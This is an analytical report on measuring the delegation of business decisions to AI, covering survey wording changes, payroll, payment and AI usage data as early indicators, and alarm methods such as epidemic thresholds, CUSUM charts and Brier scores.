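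In the European Union, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to figures from the EU's statistics agency, Eurostat, reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Denmark had the highest rate, 42%, and Romania the lowest, 5.2%. The Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives the 2024 EU rate as 13.5%, so nearly a third of the firms that used AI in 2025 had probably started within a year. The EU rate isn't directly comparable with the American 18%, because 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees and the EU figures exclude firms that small. Yearly surveys would also be slow for early warning, since a change just after one survey wouldn't show until the next.

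The British government published its second national survey of AI adoption, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), in October 2026. Interviewers telephoned a representative sample of 3,503 businesses between January and April and held longer follow-up interviews with 50 of them. The research covers adoption, its barriers, and human input or oversight. Of these surveys, it comes closest to a national statistic on who checks what AI does. But it has run only twice, and its newest answers were almost six months old when it was published.

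### Two changes of wording in a year

The Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". To show why the wording matters, Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, compares a firm that needs AI to make what it sells with one that uses it only to automate customer service. Both could reasonably say they use AI, but the old question was aimed at the first.

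The measured rate rose from about 10% in September to 17.3% in November. Some of that could be real growth, but most of it must come from the wording, since the rate had risen by only about four points in the previous year. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that one Census economist opposed the wording change because it would end the series that had tracked adoption since 2023. Ramp, which sells payment cards to businesses, supported the change because back-office uses matter. That argument is reasonable for tracking delegation, since invoices, refunds and hiring are mostly back-office work.

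A single conversion factor cannot correct for the break, because the jump differed by sector. Allen calculates that the rate rose by 47% in professional services, which implies a change from about 23% to 33%, and by 159% in manufacturing, which implies a change from about 5% to 12%. The professional services rate went from nearly five times the manufacturing rate to less than three times, although the firms themselves had hardly changed. Multiplying the old manufacturing rate by the national ratio of 1.73 would give about 8%, which is a third too low.

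The Census Bureau could have measured the national jump with a single overlapping survey, giving the old question to a random half of one group and the new question to the other half. With about 10,000 answers to each question, the estimated difference of 7.3 points would have had a margin of error of about one point. Estimates for separate sectors would have needed several such surveys.

The second change came less than a year later, on 19 October 2026, when the Census Bureau began asking whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison quotes the Bureau's explanation that it updated the wording because of Executive Order 14434, issued the previous month. The examples also changed from technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to uses, such as forecasting, pricing and customer service.

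The first two results under this wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, after 24.6% in the last survey under the old one. Health care dropped sharply, from 27.6% to 24.6%, but comparing each group with its own earlier answers suggests no national break. The two groups that saw the new wording reported 12-week rises of 2.4 and 2.6 points, within the range of 1.8 to 3.2 points seen in the previous six surveys. This comparison could miss effects that cancel out, for example if the new name made some firms less likely to report AI use while the new examples reminded others of software they had forgotten. Still, it suggests that changing only the name can disrupt the results less than changing which activities count.

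### Firms' plans against their later use

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, a leading indicator that anyone can check half a year later. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that from 2023 to 2026, expected use was within two percentage points of actual use on average, but accuracy varied greatly between industries.

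That average covers different kinds of error. In their abstract, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, describe adoption that was at first slower than firms expected, then faster for a short period, and recently close to expectations. Two points is also a large error when only 5% of firms use AI. Newer Census figures allow a few further comparisons:

| When firms answered | Use at the time | Use they expected | Use later |
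|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 5.7% (September 2024) |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 17.9% | 22% | 21.1% (May to July 2026) |
| March and April 2026 | 19.4% | No more than 23% | 24.1% (September to mid-October 2026) |

The expectation in the first row comes from the Taipei Times (2024), and the later rate is calculated from Allen's figures for growth in the following year. Firms expected a rise of 1.2 points, but the actual rise was about 0.3, so assuming no change would have been more accurate. In 2026 their plans were much more accurate than assuming no change, though the last row shows them underestimating again. That row includes one survey with the new wording, but leaving it out doesn't change the conclusion.

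The middle row is less clear. TechInformed, reporting on the same government paper, gives expected use of just over 20% in the last quarter of 2025 and actual use of just over 21% two quarters later. Whether firms slightly overestimated or underestimated their use depends on which weeks one averages. TechInformed also notes that firms in finance and professional services underestimated the growth in their own use. A panel might well include these sectors for early warning, but their plans would have led analysts to expect too little growth.

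The predicted total can also be accurate when many individual firms' plans are not. Suppose four non-users in a group of 100 firms plan to start using AI. If two of them do, and two others start without having planned to, the predicted total is exactly right even though half the plans failed. The published rates can't show whether this happened, but the Census Bureau could check because many firms answer more than once during their year in the sample. If firms that plan to use AI are much more likely to start than firms that don't plan to, the question helps predict what individual firms will do as well as the total, and analysts could trust it more when the mix of firms changes.

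### Broad coverage of the wrong question

The Census survey reaches firms better than any new panel that could be built quickly. It covers every sector except farming, includes tiny firms, and produces results within three weeks. Its main weakness for tracking delegation is that each firm leaves after a year. If a firm adopted AI and stopped checking its output two years later, the survey could not record both changes.

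The questions are a bigger problem. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), in the version with extra AI questions, includes a note defining AI as able to perform tasks "such as decision-making", but has no question about who makes the decisions. The closest question asks whether AI performed a task previously done by an employee. An accounts office where AI now matches invoices to orders would answer yes, even if a clerk decides on each payment. A new online shop whose AI system has always set the prices could answer no, because no employee ever did that work.

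Worker surveys have moved somewhat closer to measuring delegation. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026 about ten work tasks. For 20% of them, AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor. Workers kept 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. The survey measures the delegation of work, not of authority. Someone who gets a data analysis from AI instead of a colleague may still decide what to do about it. A lack of edits is also as ambiguous as a low override rate.

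Proposed improvements would leave the same gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* recommends adding three monthly questions to the survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the US unemployment rate. The questions would cover whether workers use generative AI for their job, how often, and whether their employer provided it.

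### Three draft questions about delegation

The Census Bureau has twice added a temporary set of AI questions, so it could add a few on delegation in the same way. The following drafts are hypothetical, and nobody has tested them:

1. In the last two weeks, how did this business usually make each of these decisions: paying an invoice, refunding a customer, ordering stock, setting a price, scheduling staff? (Software decided and acted without approval / Software recommended and a person approved / A person decided without a recommendation / Does not apply / Do not know)
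2. Think of the last 20 recommendations from software that a person at this business approved. For about how many did that person open the underlying record first? (None / 1–9 / 10–19 / All 20 / Do not know)
3. What is the largest payment that software can make for this business without a person's approval? (None / Up to $1,000 / Up to $10,000 / More than $10,000 / No limit / Do not know)

A follow-up to the first question would ask whether the software uses AI. Keeping the two questions separate would let the main series continue even if the government renamed AI again, and would show when a firm replaced older automatic rules with AI. Asking about particular decisions should also leave less room for interpretation than asking about "use".

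The second question is meant to identify cases like the clerk who approves 600 payments a day, whom the first question would record as a person approving recommendations. It is the weakest of the three because whoever fills in the form may not know what the clerk does, and few managers will want to admit that nobody opens the records. The third is probably the most reliable because the respondent can look up the answer in the payment system's settings, but it covers only formal authority. All three would miss an AI system that draws up a shortlist from which people make a real choice.

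The existing sample is large enough to detect early changes nationally. If 2% of firms said that software usually paid invoices without approval, and the true rate rose to 2.5%, two surveys with 20,000 responses each would have a better than 90% chance of showing a significant rise. In a sector with 1,000 responses in each survey, the rate would have to rise from 2% to just over 4% for an 80% chance. Misunderstandings of the question could hide changes this small. If 1% of firms without such software chose that answer by mistake, about half of an observed 2% would be error.

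The questions would therefore need testing before anyone published a rate. The British researchers used cognitive testing, which usually means asking people how they understood a question and why they gave their answer. Auditors could then visit a few hundred of the responding firms and compare their answers with payment logs and permissions. If firms that reported no automatic payments often turned out to have them, the Census Bureau could correct the estimate or drop the question before the series became so long that people were reluctant to break it.

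## Payroll, payment and usage records as sentinel data

Auditors could check what firms say in surveys against records that other companies already keep. Payroll companies know whom firms employ, card companies know what firms buy, and AI companies know what their customers ask AI models to do. These records arrive quickly, and nobody has to fill in a form. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and most contain little information about who makes decisions.

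### Young workers as canaries

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab built its Canaries Dashboard to give an early signal from a sample it knows is unrepresentative. The data come from ADP, a payroll company that pays about one in six American workers. The first sample, described in the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), consists of 25,000 firms that used ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, these firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupations the lab could identify, or roughly 3% of American workers.

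The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by their exposure to AI and divides them into fifths. The most exposed fifth of occupations employs 38.3% of the workers in the sample, and the least exposed fifth employs only 6.4%. These are the yearly changes in employment:

| Workers | Period | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | Since November 2022 | +1.1% | +2.0% |
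| Ages 22–25 | Since November 2022 | −3.8% | +2.0% |
| Women aged 22–25 | Since November 2022 | −4.5% | +1.3% |
| Men aged 22–25 | Since November 2022 | −2.5% | +2.7% |
| Women aged 22–25 | Past year | −5.4% | −3.6% |
| Men aged 22–25 | Past year | −3.1% | +1.1% |

The first two rows come from the lab's research note and the others from the dashboard's July 2026 release. At the rates in the second row, young people's employment would have fallen by about 12% by April 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 7% in the least exposed. Employment fell substantially among young software developers and customer service staff but grew among older workers in those jobs. Among home health aides, who have little exposure to AI, employment grew fastest in the youngest group.

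In the last two rows, young women's employment in the most exposed jobs fell faster in the past year than before. It also fell in the least exposed jobs, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 5.8 points to 1.8. Something other than AI probably caused part of the decline, so the faster fall alone does not show that AI's effect is growing.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude, suggests one reason why young workers might be affected first. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and a hiring slowdown affects people looking for a first job before it affects those who already have one. Because that would be true whatever caused the slowdown, young workers, like dead crows, may be a sensitive sentinel but not a specific one.

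If young workers are a leading indicator, older workers should show similar patterns later. The lab sees muted evidence of this up to age 34, but ageing alone could explain some of it. If firms hired fewer 24-year-olds in 2023, they may have fewer 27-year-olds in 2026, even if AI has no effect on 27-year-olds. Analysts could separate the two explanations by following people born in the same year instead of fixed age groups.

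### The dispute over the cause

The lab presents its results as correlations. When its researchers controlled for the widest set of other factors, the declines in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. They think earlier declines, which are included in the rates since November 2022, probably had other causes. The drop in 2023 was real, but an analyst who blamed AI for it would probably have been wrong.

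Using the same firms throughout prevents changes in ADP's customer base from distorting the trend, but it leaves out new firms, firms that closed and firms that changed payroll provider. For example, a start-up that used AI from its first day instead of hiring junior staff would not appear in the sample.

The lab's note also summarises studies that disagree with its findings. One, from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, used the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate and found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. This doesn't contradict the dashboard, because workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample. If they were spread across occupations like everyone else, a 12% fall in their employment in the most exposed jobs would reduce total employment by only about 0.3%, which a household survey could easily miss.

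Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark is harder to reconcile with an effect of AI. They found the same age pattern, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, firms that encouraged its use should have changed more, unless workers elsewhere used it just as much. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, using American data, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. These results could both be right, because encouraging staff to use AI is different from adopting it.

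Lambert and Schindler found that junior workers' share of hiring fell in jobs exposed to AI, but that exposure to remote work could explain the fall. The original Stanford study reports that its results hold after controlling for remote work. AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, so the two effects are hard to separate. As with the lichens beside a busy London road, the sentinel may be responding to a different cause from the one the analyst means to measure.

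Job losses, even if AI caused them, are different from a loss of decision authority. The dashboard comes closer to measuring delegation when the lab groups occupations by how people use AI. Young people's employment fell, or grew less, in occupations where more of the recorded AI use was automation, meaning that users hand over whole tasks. The share of augmentation, where people and AI work together, showed no clear relationship with employment. This is a little puzzling because the two shares add up to nearly 100% of chat use overall, so a relationship with one would normally appear in reverse with the other. The lab took these usage shares from Anthropic, so this result depends on Anthropic's methods.

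### How Anthropic classifies conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled a million chat conversations and a million records from the API, which customers' software uses to send requests to Claude. Claude then sorted the conversations and records into five types.

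Two types of conversation count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task with little discussion, such as translating a document. In a "feedback loop", Claude does the task and the user responds to the result, for example by asking for a more casual version of an email. In the other three types, which count as augmentation, the user works on a task with Claude over several rounds, asks for comments on their own work, or asks for an explanation.

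The index separately measures "AI autonomy", the degree to which users leave decisions to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translating a paragraph into French is highly automated but involves little autonomy, because the original text largely determines the translation. Conversely, someone might spend an hour revising a website with Claude but leave most layout and code choices to it.

Automation and autonomy can rank the same channels in opposite orders. In November 2025, about three-quarters of API records counted as automation, compared with 45% of chat conversations, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Autonomy seems closer to delegation in the sense used here, but it covers only decisions about how to do a task. For example, Claude may design a whole website while the site's owner decides whether to publish it.

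Appel and colleagues checked their chat classifiers, including the one for autonomy, against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations. They describe the results as directionally accurate rather than exact. That may be enough to compare kinds of use, but correcting a rate for misclassification would require estimates of the classifiers' sensitivity and specificity.

### Automation up, then down

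During 2025, the share of automated chat conversations rose and then fell by about half that amount. The chat figures below come from Anthropic's summary of the January 2026 edition, and the August API figure comes from Anthropic (2025).

| Data from | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 55% | Not yet tracked |
| March 2025 | 42% | 55% | Not yet tracked |
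| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |

Directive conversations rose from 27% in January to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. With a million conversations, random sampling error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so chance doesn't explain these changes. But the rise was a poor basis for a forecast, because continuing it would have given about 44% in November.

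Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as memory between conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. They also used a newer version of Claude to classify the November data. They say changing the classifier usually has a modest effect, but this change may account for part of the four-point fall in automation.

The next edition, Anthropic (2026), used data from one week in February 2026. Augmentation in chat rose slightly, to 53% according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, while chat users also gave Claude more autonomy. Automation in the API fell sharply, even though the same edition describes coding work as moving from chat to more automated API workflows.

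A change in what the records contain may explain the apparent contradiction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to make up a large share of the API sample, and it splits a job into many small requests. Each API record in the November sample contained a single request and reply, with no link to earlier ones. If that was still true in February, the classifier couldn't tell whether a person had looked at the work between requests. PPC Land also attributes the fall to how workflows are classified.

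In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and compared its products. Autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when producing the same kind of output. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Delegation could therefore grow because people switch products, even if behaviour within each product stays the same, and a panel covering only chat would miss that growth.

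Usage logs accumulate by the hour, but publication is slower. In mid-November, Anthropic's index page still listed 26 June as its last update.

### What one company's customers can show

Anthropic's customers are a poor sample of the workforce. For the June edition, Anthropic linked survey answers to usage data for about 9,700 people. Only 12% of these people were women, and roughly 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers.

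The mix of customers also changes. In the February data, people who had used Claude for at least six months were much less likely to hand over whole tasks than newer users. Suppose automation accounts for 40% of experienced users' conversations and 50% of new users'. If new users' share of conversations grows from 20% to 60%, the overall automation share rises from 42% to 46% even though nobody has changed how they work.

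Counting conversations also doesn't measure how many decisions are delegated. About 0.24% of Anthropic's API records in November 2025 involved building and maintaining systems for processing invoices. A programmer's request for such a system might appear in the data once, while the finished software pays thousands of invoices without sending anything to Claude. Conversely, Claude might process 1,000 invoices through the API before a clerk carefully checks every one. Anthropic's records would show 1,000 automated requests but not the clerk's decisions.

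The index is more useful for finding where people have begun to hand tasks over. Between November and February, the shares of API traffic for automated sales outreach and for trading and market operations at least doubled. A panel's designers could use this to decide which departments to audit first, but they would still need the audit. The market work included proposing investments and informing traders, in which a person may have made the final decision.

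According to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), Anthropic's economists expect a related measure comparing AI use with employment to be most useful while AI's effects are ambiguous. A shock as obvious as the first months of COVID-19 might need no special tracker. But ambiguous effects are also the hardest to distinguish from changes in customers or classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) also points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results.

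Data from other AI suppliers would help show which changes are specific to Anthropic. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Microsoft studied 200,000 conversations with its assistant Copilot and found that knowledge workers and customer service staff were particularly exposed, but warned against equating what AI can do with automation. The Stanford lab also plans to try OpenAI's published measure of exposure. To form a panel, the suppliers would need to apply the same definition of delegation to data from the same weeks.

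### Payments for AI

Card payments show which firms buy AI. The payment company Ramp calculates the Ramp AI Index from its customers' spending, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now includes the index in its public database, FRED. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. The data series titles refer to "Ramp businesses", so the figure describes Ramp's customers, not all American firms. The Census Bureau's figure soon after was about 25%.

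The Ramp index and the Census survey both rank the information sector first and finance second. Health care comes behind manufacturing and retail in the Ramp index, but it was ahead of retail in the Census figures from spring 2026. Ramp's health care customers may be unusual, or health care providers may rely more on AI built into other software, which the index doesn't count. The index also leaves out free tools.

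The index is quick, with September figures available by 19 October, but it counts a firm that pays for one chatbot subscription the same as a firm that runs its purchasing department with AI agents. Payment companies could measure delegation much more directly with their own approval records. If these records show whether a person or software released each payment, a payment company could calculate the share released without a human step. It still wouldn't know whether the people who approved the other payments had looked at the invoices.

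### Figures from inside AI companies

The most direct figure on delegation in these sources comes from Google DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code by October 2026, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If that figure fell to 80%, the share of changes without human involvement would rise by two-thirds, from about 12% to 20%.

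"Steer or contribute" is a broad category, however, and could include both an engineer who designed the change and one who typed a single sentence of instructions. The count also doesn't weight changes by importance. The figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's estimate that AI leads 26% of its research and development, because the two companies count different things.

DeepMind's October report also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible, but a panel would do better to rely on a fixed measure that the company repeats every quarter.

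*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the company could be a leading indicator of how AI will change work across the economy, which would make it a sentinel. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This reading time can help to rule out full human review, much as 45 seconds per invoice does for the clerk.

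*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. This isn't the share of decisions that people make, because an agent that acts without asking for approval doesn't have to wait. The delays give Anthropic a reason to let agents ask less often. Other firms may have the same reason, but few build their own AI models or have staff who know them as well, so we can't tell from Anthropic's experience how soon they will do the same.

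### Rating the sources

The ratings below are judgements. Closeness is how directly a source measures who decides, and independence is how little its publisher gains from a particular result. The sources that measure delegation most directly cover the fewest kinds of firm and come from companies that sell AI. A panel could use the faster, broader sources to choose where to send auditors, but it would need the auditors to find out who decides.

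| Source | Closeness to delegation | Speed | Representativeness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries Dashboard | Low: tracks jobs | High: monthly updates | Low to medium: established firms that use ADP | High, except where it uses Anthropic's data |
| Anthropic Economic Index: automation share | Low to medium: tracks tasks handed over | Medium: new editions every few months | Low: Claude users | Low |
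| Anthropic Economic Index: AI autonomy | Medium: tracks choices left to Claude within a task | Medium: new editions every few months | Low: Claude users | Low |
| Ramp AI Index | Low: tracks purchases | High: results within about three weeks | Low to medium: Ramp's customers | Medium |
| Google DeepMind's code figure | High, for one kind of decision | Unknown: one figure so far | Very low: one AI company | Low |
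| Anthropic's figures on its own staff | Medium: tracks the capacity to review | Medium: two months from August data to publication | Very low: one AI company | Low |

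## From signal to alarm: thresholds, false alarms and calibration

Even if auditors can establish who decides, a panel's figure will go up and down each quarter for reasons that don't matter. The analysts therefore need a rule, fixed in advance, for how large a rise counts as an alarm, like the one influenza networks use every winter.

### A threshold from past winters

In *Establishing influenza epidemic thresholds and intensity levels in Türkiye*, Ontas (2026) describes the three-step moving epidemic method as the approach that ECDC and WHO's European office endorse.

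The first step is to find the epidemic weeks in each past season. Analysts look for the run of consecutive weeks that contains the largest share of the season's cases, first for a run of one week, then two, and so on. They stop when another week would add too little. Suppose doctors in a hypothetical town saw 1,000 cases last winter:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
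| Cases | 10 | 20 | 25 | 60 | 180 | 300 | 220 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 15 |

The week with the most cases has 30% of the total, the top two weeks have 52%, and the top six have 91%. A seventh week would add 2.5 percentage points, so if the cut-off is 3 points, the epidemic lasted from week 4 to week 9.

The second step sets the threshold from the weeks before each epidemic. As *Estimation of influenza incidence and analysis of epidemic characteristics*, a study of the Chinese province of Zhejiang, explains, analysts take the highest 30 ÷ *N* values from each of *N* seasons, which makes about 30 values in all. The threshold is the upper limit of their one-sided 95% interval. If the values are roughly normal, a simple version is:

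threshold = mean + 1.645 × standard deviation

The town has data from ten past seasons, and each season contributes three values. Last winter's are 10, 20 and 25. If all 30 values have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6, the threshold is about 30 cases a week. A new season that begins with weekly counts of 12, 19, 27 and 41 triggers the alert in its fourth week.

The third step uses the epidemic weeks of past seasons to set higher thresholds for intensity. *Applying the moving epidemic method to determine influenza epidemic and intensity thresholds*, for example, defines five levels for Tunisia, starting with a baseline below the epidemic threshold.

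Vega et al. (2013), in *Influenza surveillance in Europe*, tested the method by cross-validation, checking it on data left out of the calculation. Its sensitivity was 71.8%, its specificity 95.5%, and the median delay one week.

The method needs several seasons of consistent data, which delegation doesn't have. A follow-up on intensity levels, also titled *Influenza surveillance in Europe*, included only countries with at least six consecutive seasons of data and no major changes to their surveillance systems. The shape of the season also matters. *Assessing the use of hospital staff influenza-like absence (ILA)* compared sick leave among London hospital staff with influenza-like illness in the city. Sick leave crossed its threshold first in three of five seasons, but the largest gap came in 2012/13, when influenza had no sharp peak. Delegation has no yearly peak, and if it rose steadily,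 a threshold based on past highs would trigger an alert almost every quarter.

### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, can work without past seasons. It needs only an expected value and a typical spread. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Each quarter, analysts calculate:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is how far the latest figure is above its expected value, in standard deviations. The allowance *k*, often 0.5, stops ordinary variation from building up in *S*. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a chosen threshold, *h*.

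For delegation, the CUSUM should track the quarterly rise in the delegated share rather than the share itself, because a long-running trend in the share can look like a new change. For example, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators of explosive, AI-driven growth and rates the rising share of income that goes to capital as strong evidence of it, but that share was rising long before current AI. A CUSUM of quarterly rises would stay near zero if such a trend continued at its old pace.

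Suppose delegation in a hypothetical panel normally rises by 0.5 percentage points a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and then speeds up in the second quarter:

| Quarter | Rise (points) | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

No single quarter reaches 1.645 standard deviations above normal, so a simple threshold at that level would never trigger an alarm. The CUSUM triggers one in quarter 3 if *h* is 1, but not until quarter 6 if *h* is 4.

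A low *h* is faster but produces more false alarms. These averages assume that quarterly figures are normally distributed and independent, and that a real shift raises them by one standard deviation:

| Alert level *h* | Quarters between false alarms | Quarters to detect a real shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 336 | 8.4 |

At level 4, a false alarm comes about once in 84 years, but a real shift goes unnoticed for two years. That delay would use up most of the lead time that seems plausible for a sector. At level 1, analysts would usually notice the shift within eight months but have a false alarm about every three years.

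### What a rare event does to an alarm

How often the alarm is right also depends on how often real shifts happen. Suppose that a real shift begins in 5% of quarters, and that the alarm catches 80% of shifts but also sounds in 10% of quiet quarters. In 1,000 quarters there would be 50 shifts, of which the alarm catches 40. It would also sound in 95 of the 950 quiet quarters. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be true. Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value:

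share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Influenza alerts are much easier to get right. An alert with the accuracy that Vega et al. found would be right about 87% of the time if 30% of the weeks under surveillance belonged to an epidemic, but 46% of the time if only 5% did.

For delegation, the 5% base rate is a guess. The share of the hypothetical alarm's warnings that were correct would be 7% with a base rate of 1%, and 67% with a base rate of 20%. Nobody has the data to choose one rate, so analysts should probably publish the result for several.

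A second check makes alarms much more reliable. If a separate audit has the same accuracy and makes its errors independently, an alarm that it confirms has a 77% chance of being true. An audit of the same firms using the same logs wouldn't be independent, so it would add much less. A quarter without an alarm has only about a 1% chance of containing the start of a shift.

### Calibration and the Brier score

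Publishing "30%" after an alarm is better than announcing that a shift has begun, provided that the warnings are calibrated, so that about 30% of them come true. A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. These are the scores for three ways of forecasting the same 1,000 quarters:

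| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5% every quarter | 0.048 |
| 30% after an alarm, 1% otherwise | 0.038 |
| 100% after an alarm, 0% otherwise | 0.105 |

The first forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless as a warning because it never changes. The second is also calibrated and scores about 20% better. The third uses the same alarm as the second, but treating the alarm as certain makes the score more than twice as bad as ignoring it.

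Checking calibration takes a lot of warnings. If a forecaster's warnings come true with probability *p*, the observed share in *n* independent warnings has a standard error of:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For warnings with a stated probability of 70%, reducing the standard error to 10 points takes 0.21 ÷ 0.01, or 21 warnings. Even then, the 95% range is about 20 points either way, so analysts could barely distinguish 70% from 50%. A standard error of 5 points would take 84 warnings.

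A stated probability of 30% also needs 21 warnings, since 0.3 × 0.7 equals 0.7 × 0.3. The hypothetical alarm sounds in 13.5% of quarters, so collecting that many would take about 39 years.

### One transition and many forecasts

Since a general handover of decisions to AI may happen only once, analysts would have to test their warnings on other events. They could start by issuing warnings for many places. If ten countries each ran the hypothetical panel, analysts would have 21 alarms in about four years.

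Those alarms would be worth fewer than 21 independent ones, because the countries would be using the same AI models. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the usual approximation is:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Twenty-one alarms with a correlation of only 0.1 are equivalent to seven independent ones. Fifty American states with a correlation of 0.3 would be equivalent to about three, and adding more states would hardly help because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation. An effective number of 21 would require a correlation below about 0.05, however many places took part. Countries are probably better than states because their liability and employment laws differ more.

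Firms and business functions would provide thousands of outcomes. But if 500 firms let AI issue refunds in the months after one model came out, those outcomes are closer to one independent event than to 500. As with validation, success with firms wouldn't necessarily carry over to the whole economy.

Another option is to forecast smaller events that would come before a general handover. Analysts might ask whether, within a year, a major insurer will cover payments made by AI, or the share of unreviewed refunds in retail will pass 30%. Each question has a clear answer within a reasonable time. The answers are still linked, because an insurer's decision to cover AI payments could trigger three other milestones within months. A forecaster's record on common events may also be a poor guide to their accuracy on rare ones, just as someone who forecasts rain well may not forecast hurricanes well.

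Experts could make these forecasts every quarter, and analysts could give more weight to experts with better Brier scores. This seems the easiest of the three to start now, but 20 experts who answer one question produce 20 forecasts with only one outcome to score them against. The experts also read the same reports and share the same blind spots, as happened recently with American economists.

### The recession that didn't arrive

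The Conference Board, an American business research group, publishes a monthly Leading Economic Index for the United States. According to the Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in November* (2023), the index combines ten components, including factory orders, building permits and share prices, and leads turning points in the economy by around seven months. Under the current rule, given in the Board's *Leading Economic Index June 2026* (2026), the index triggers an alarm when it is falling at an annual rate of more than 4.3% over six months and the weakness is widespread among its components.

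*Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) reported in December 2022 that the Conference Board expected a recession to begin around the end of that year or early in 2023. By October 2023, the Conference Board's leading index had fallen for 19 months, but no recession had begun. In Marketplace's *As a recession fails to materialize, some economists are changing their tune* (2023), the Conference Board's Justyna Zabinska-La Monica said the timeframe seemed to be shifting. A month later, the Conference Board forecast a short, shallow recession in the first half of 2024, which didn't happen either.

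The signal came on again in May 2025, after a revision had made April's fall larger. This time the Conference Board overruled it, forecasting a significant slowdown but no recession in *Leading Economic Index May 2025* (2025). *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Edged Down in August* (2026) reports another fall of 0.1%. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026).

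In Buyside Digest's interview *Economic Indicators Flash Red*, the Conference Board's chief economist, Dana Peterson, defends the index. She says it correctly captured a slump in manufacturing and weakness in housing. But services were strong, and most people had jobs and kept spending. She adds that the index measures changes, so a further fall counts as bad news even from a low base.

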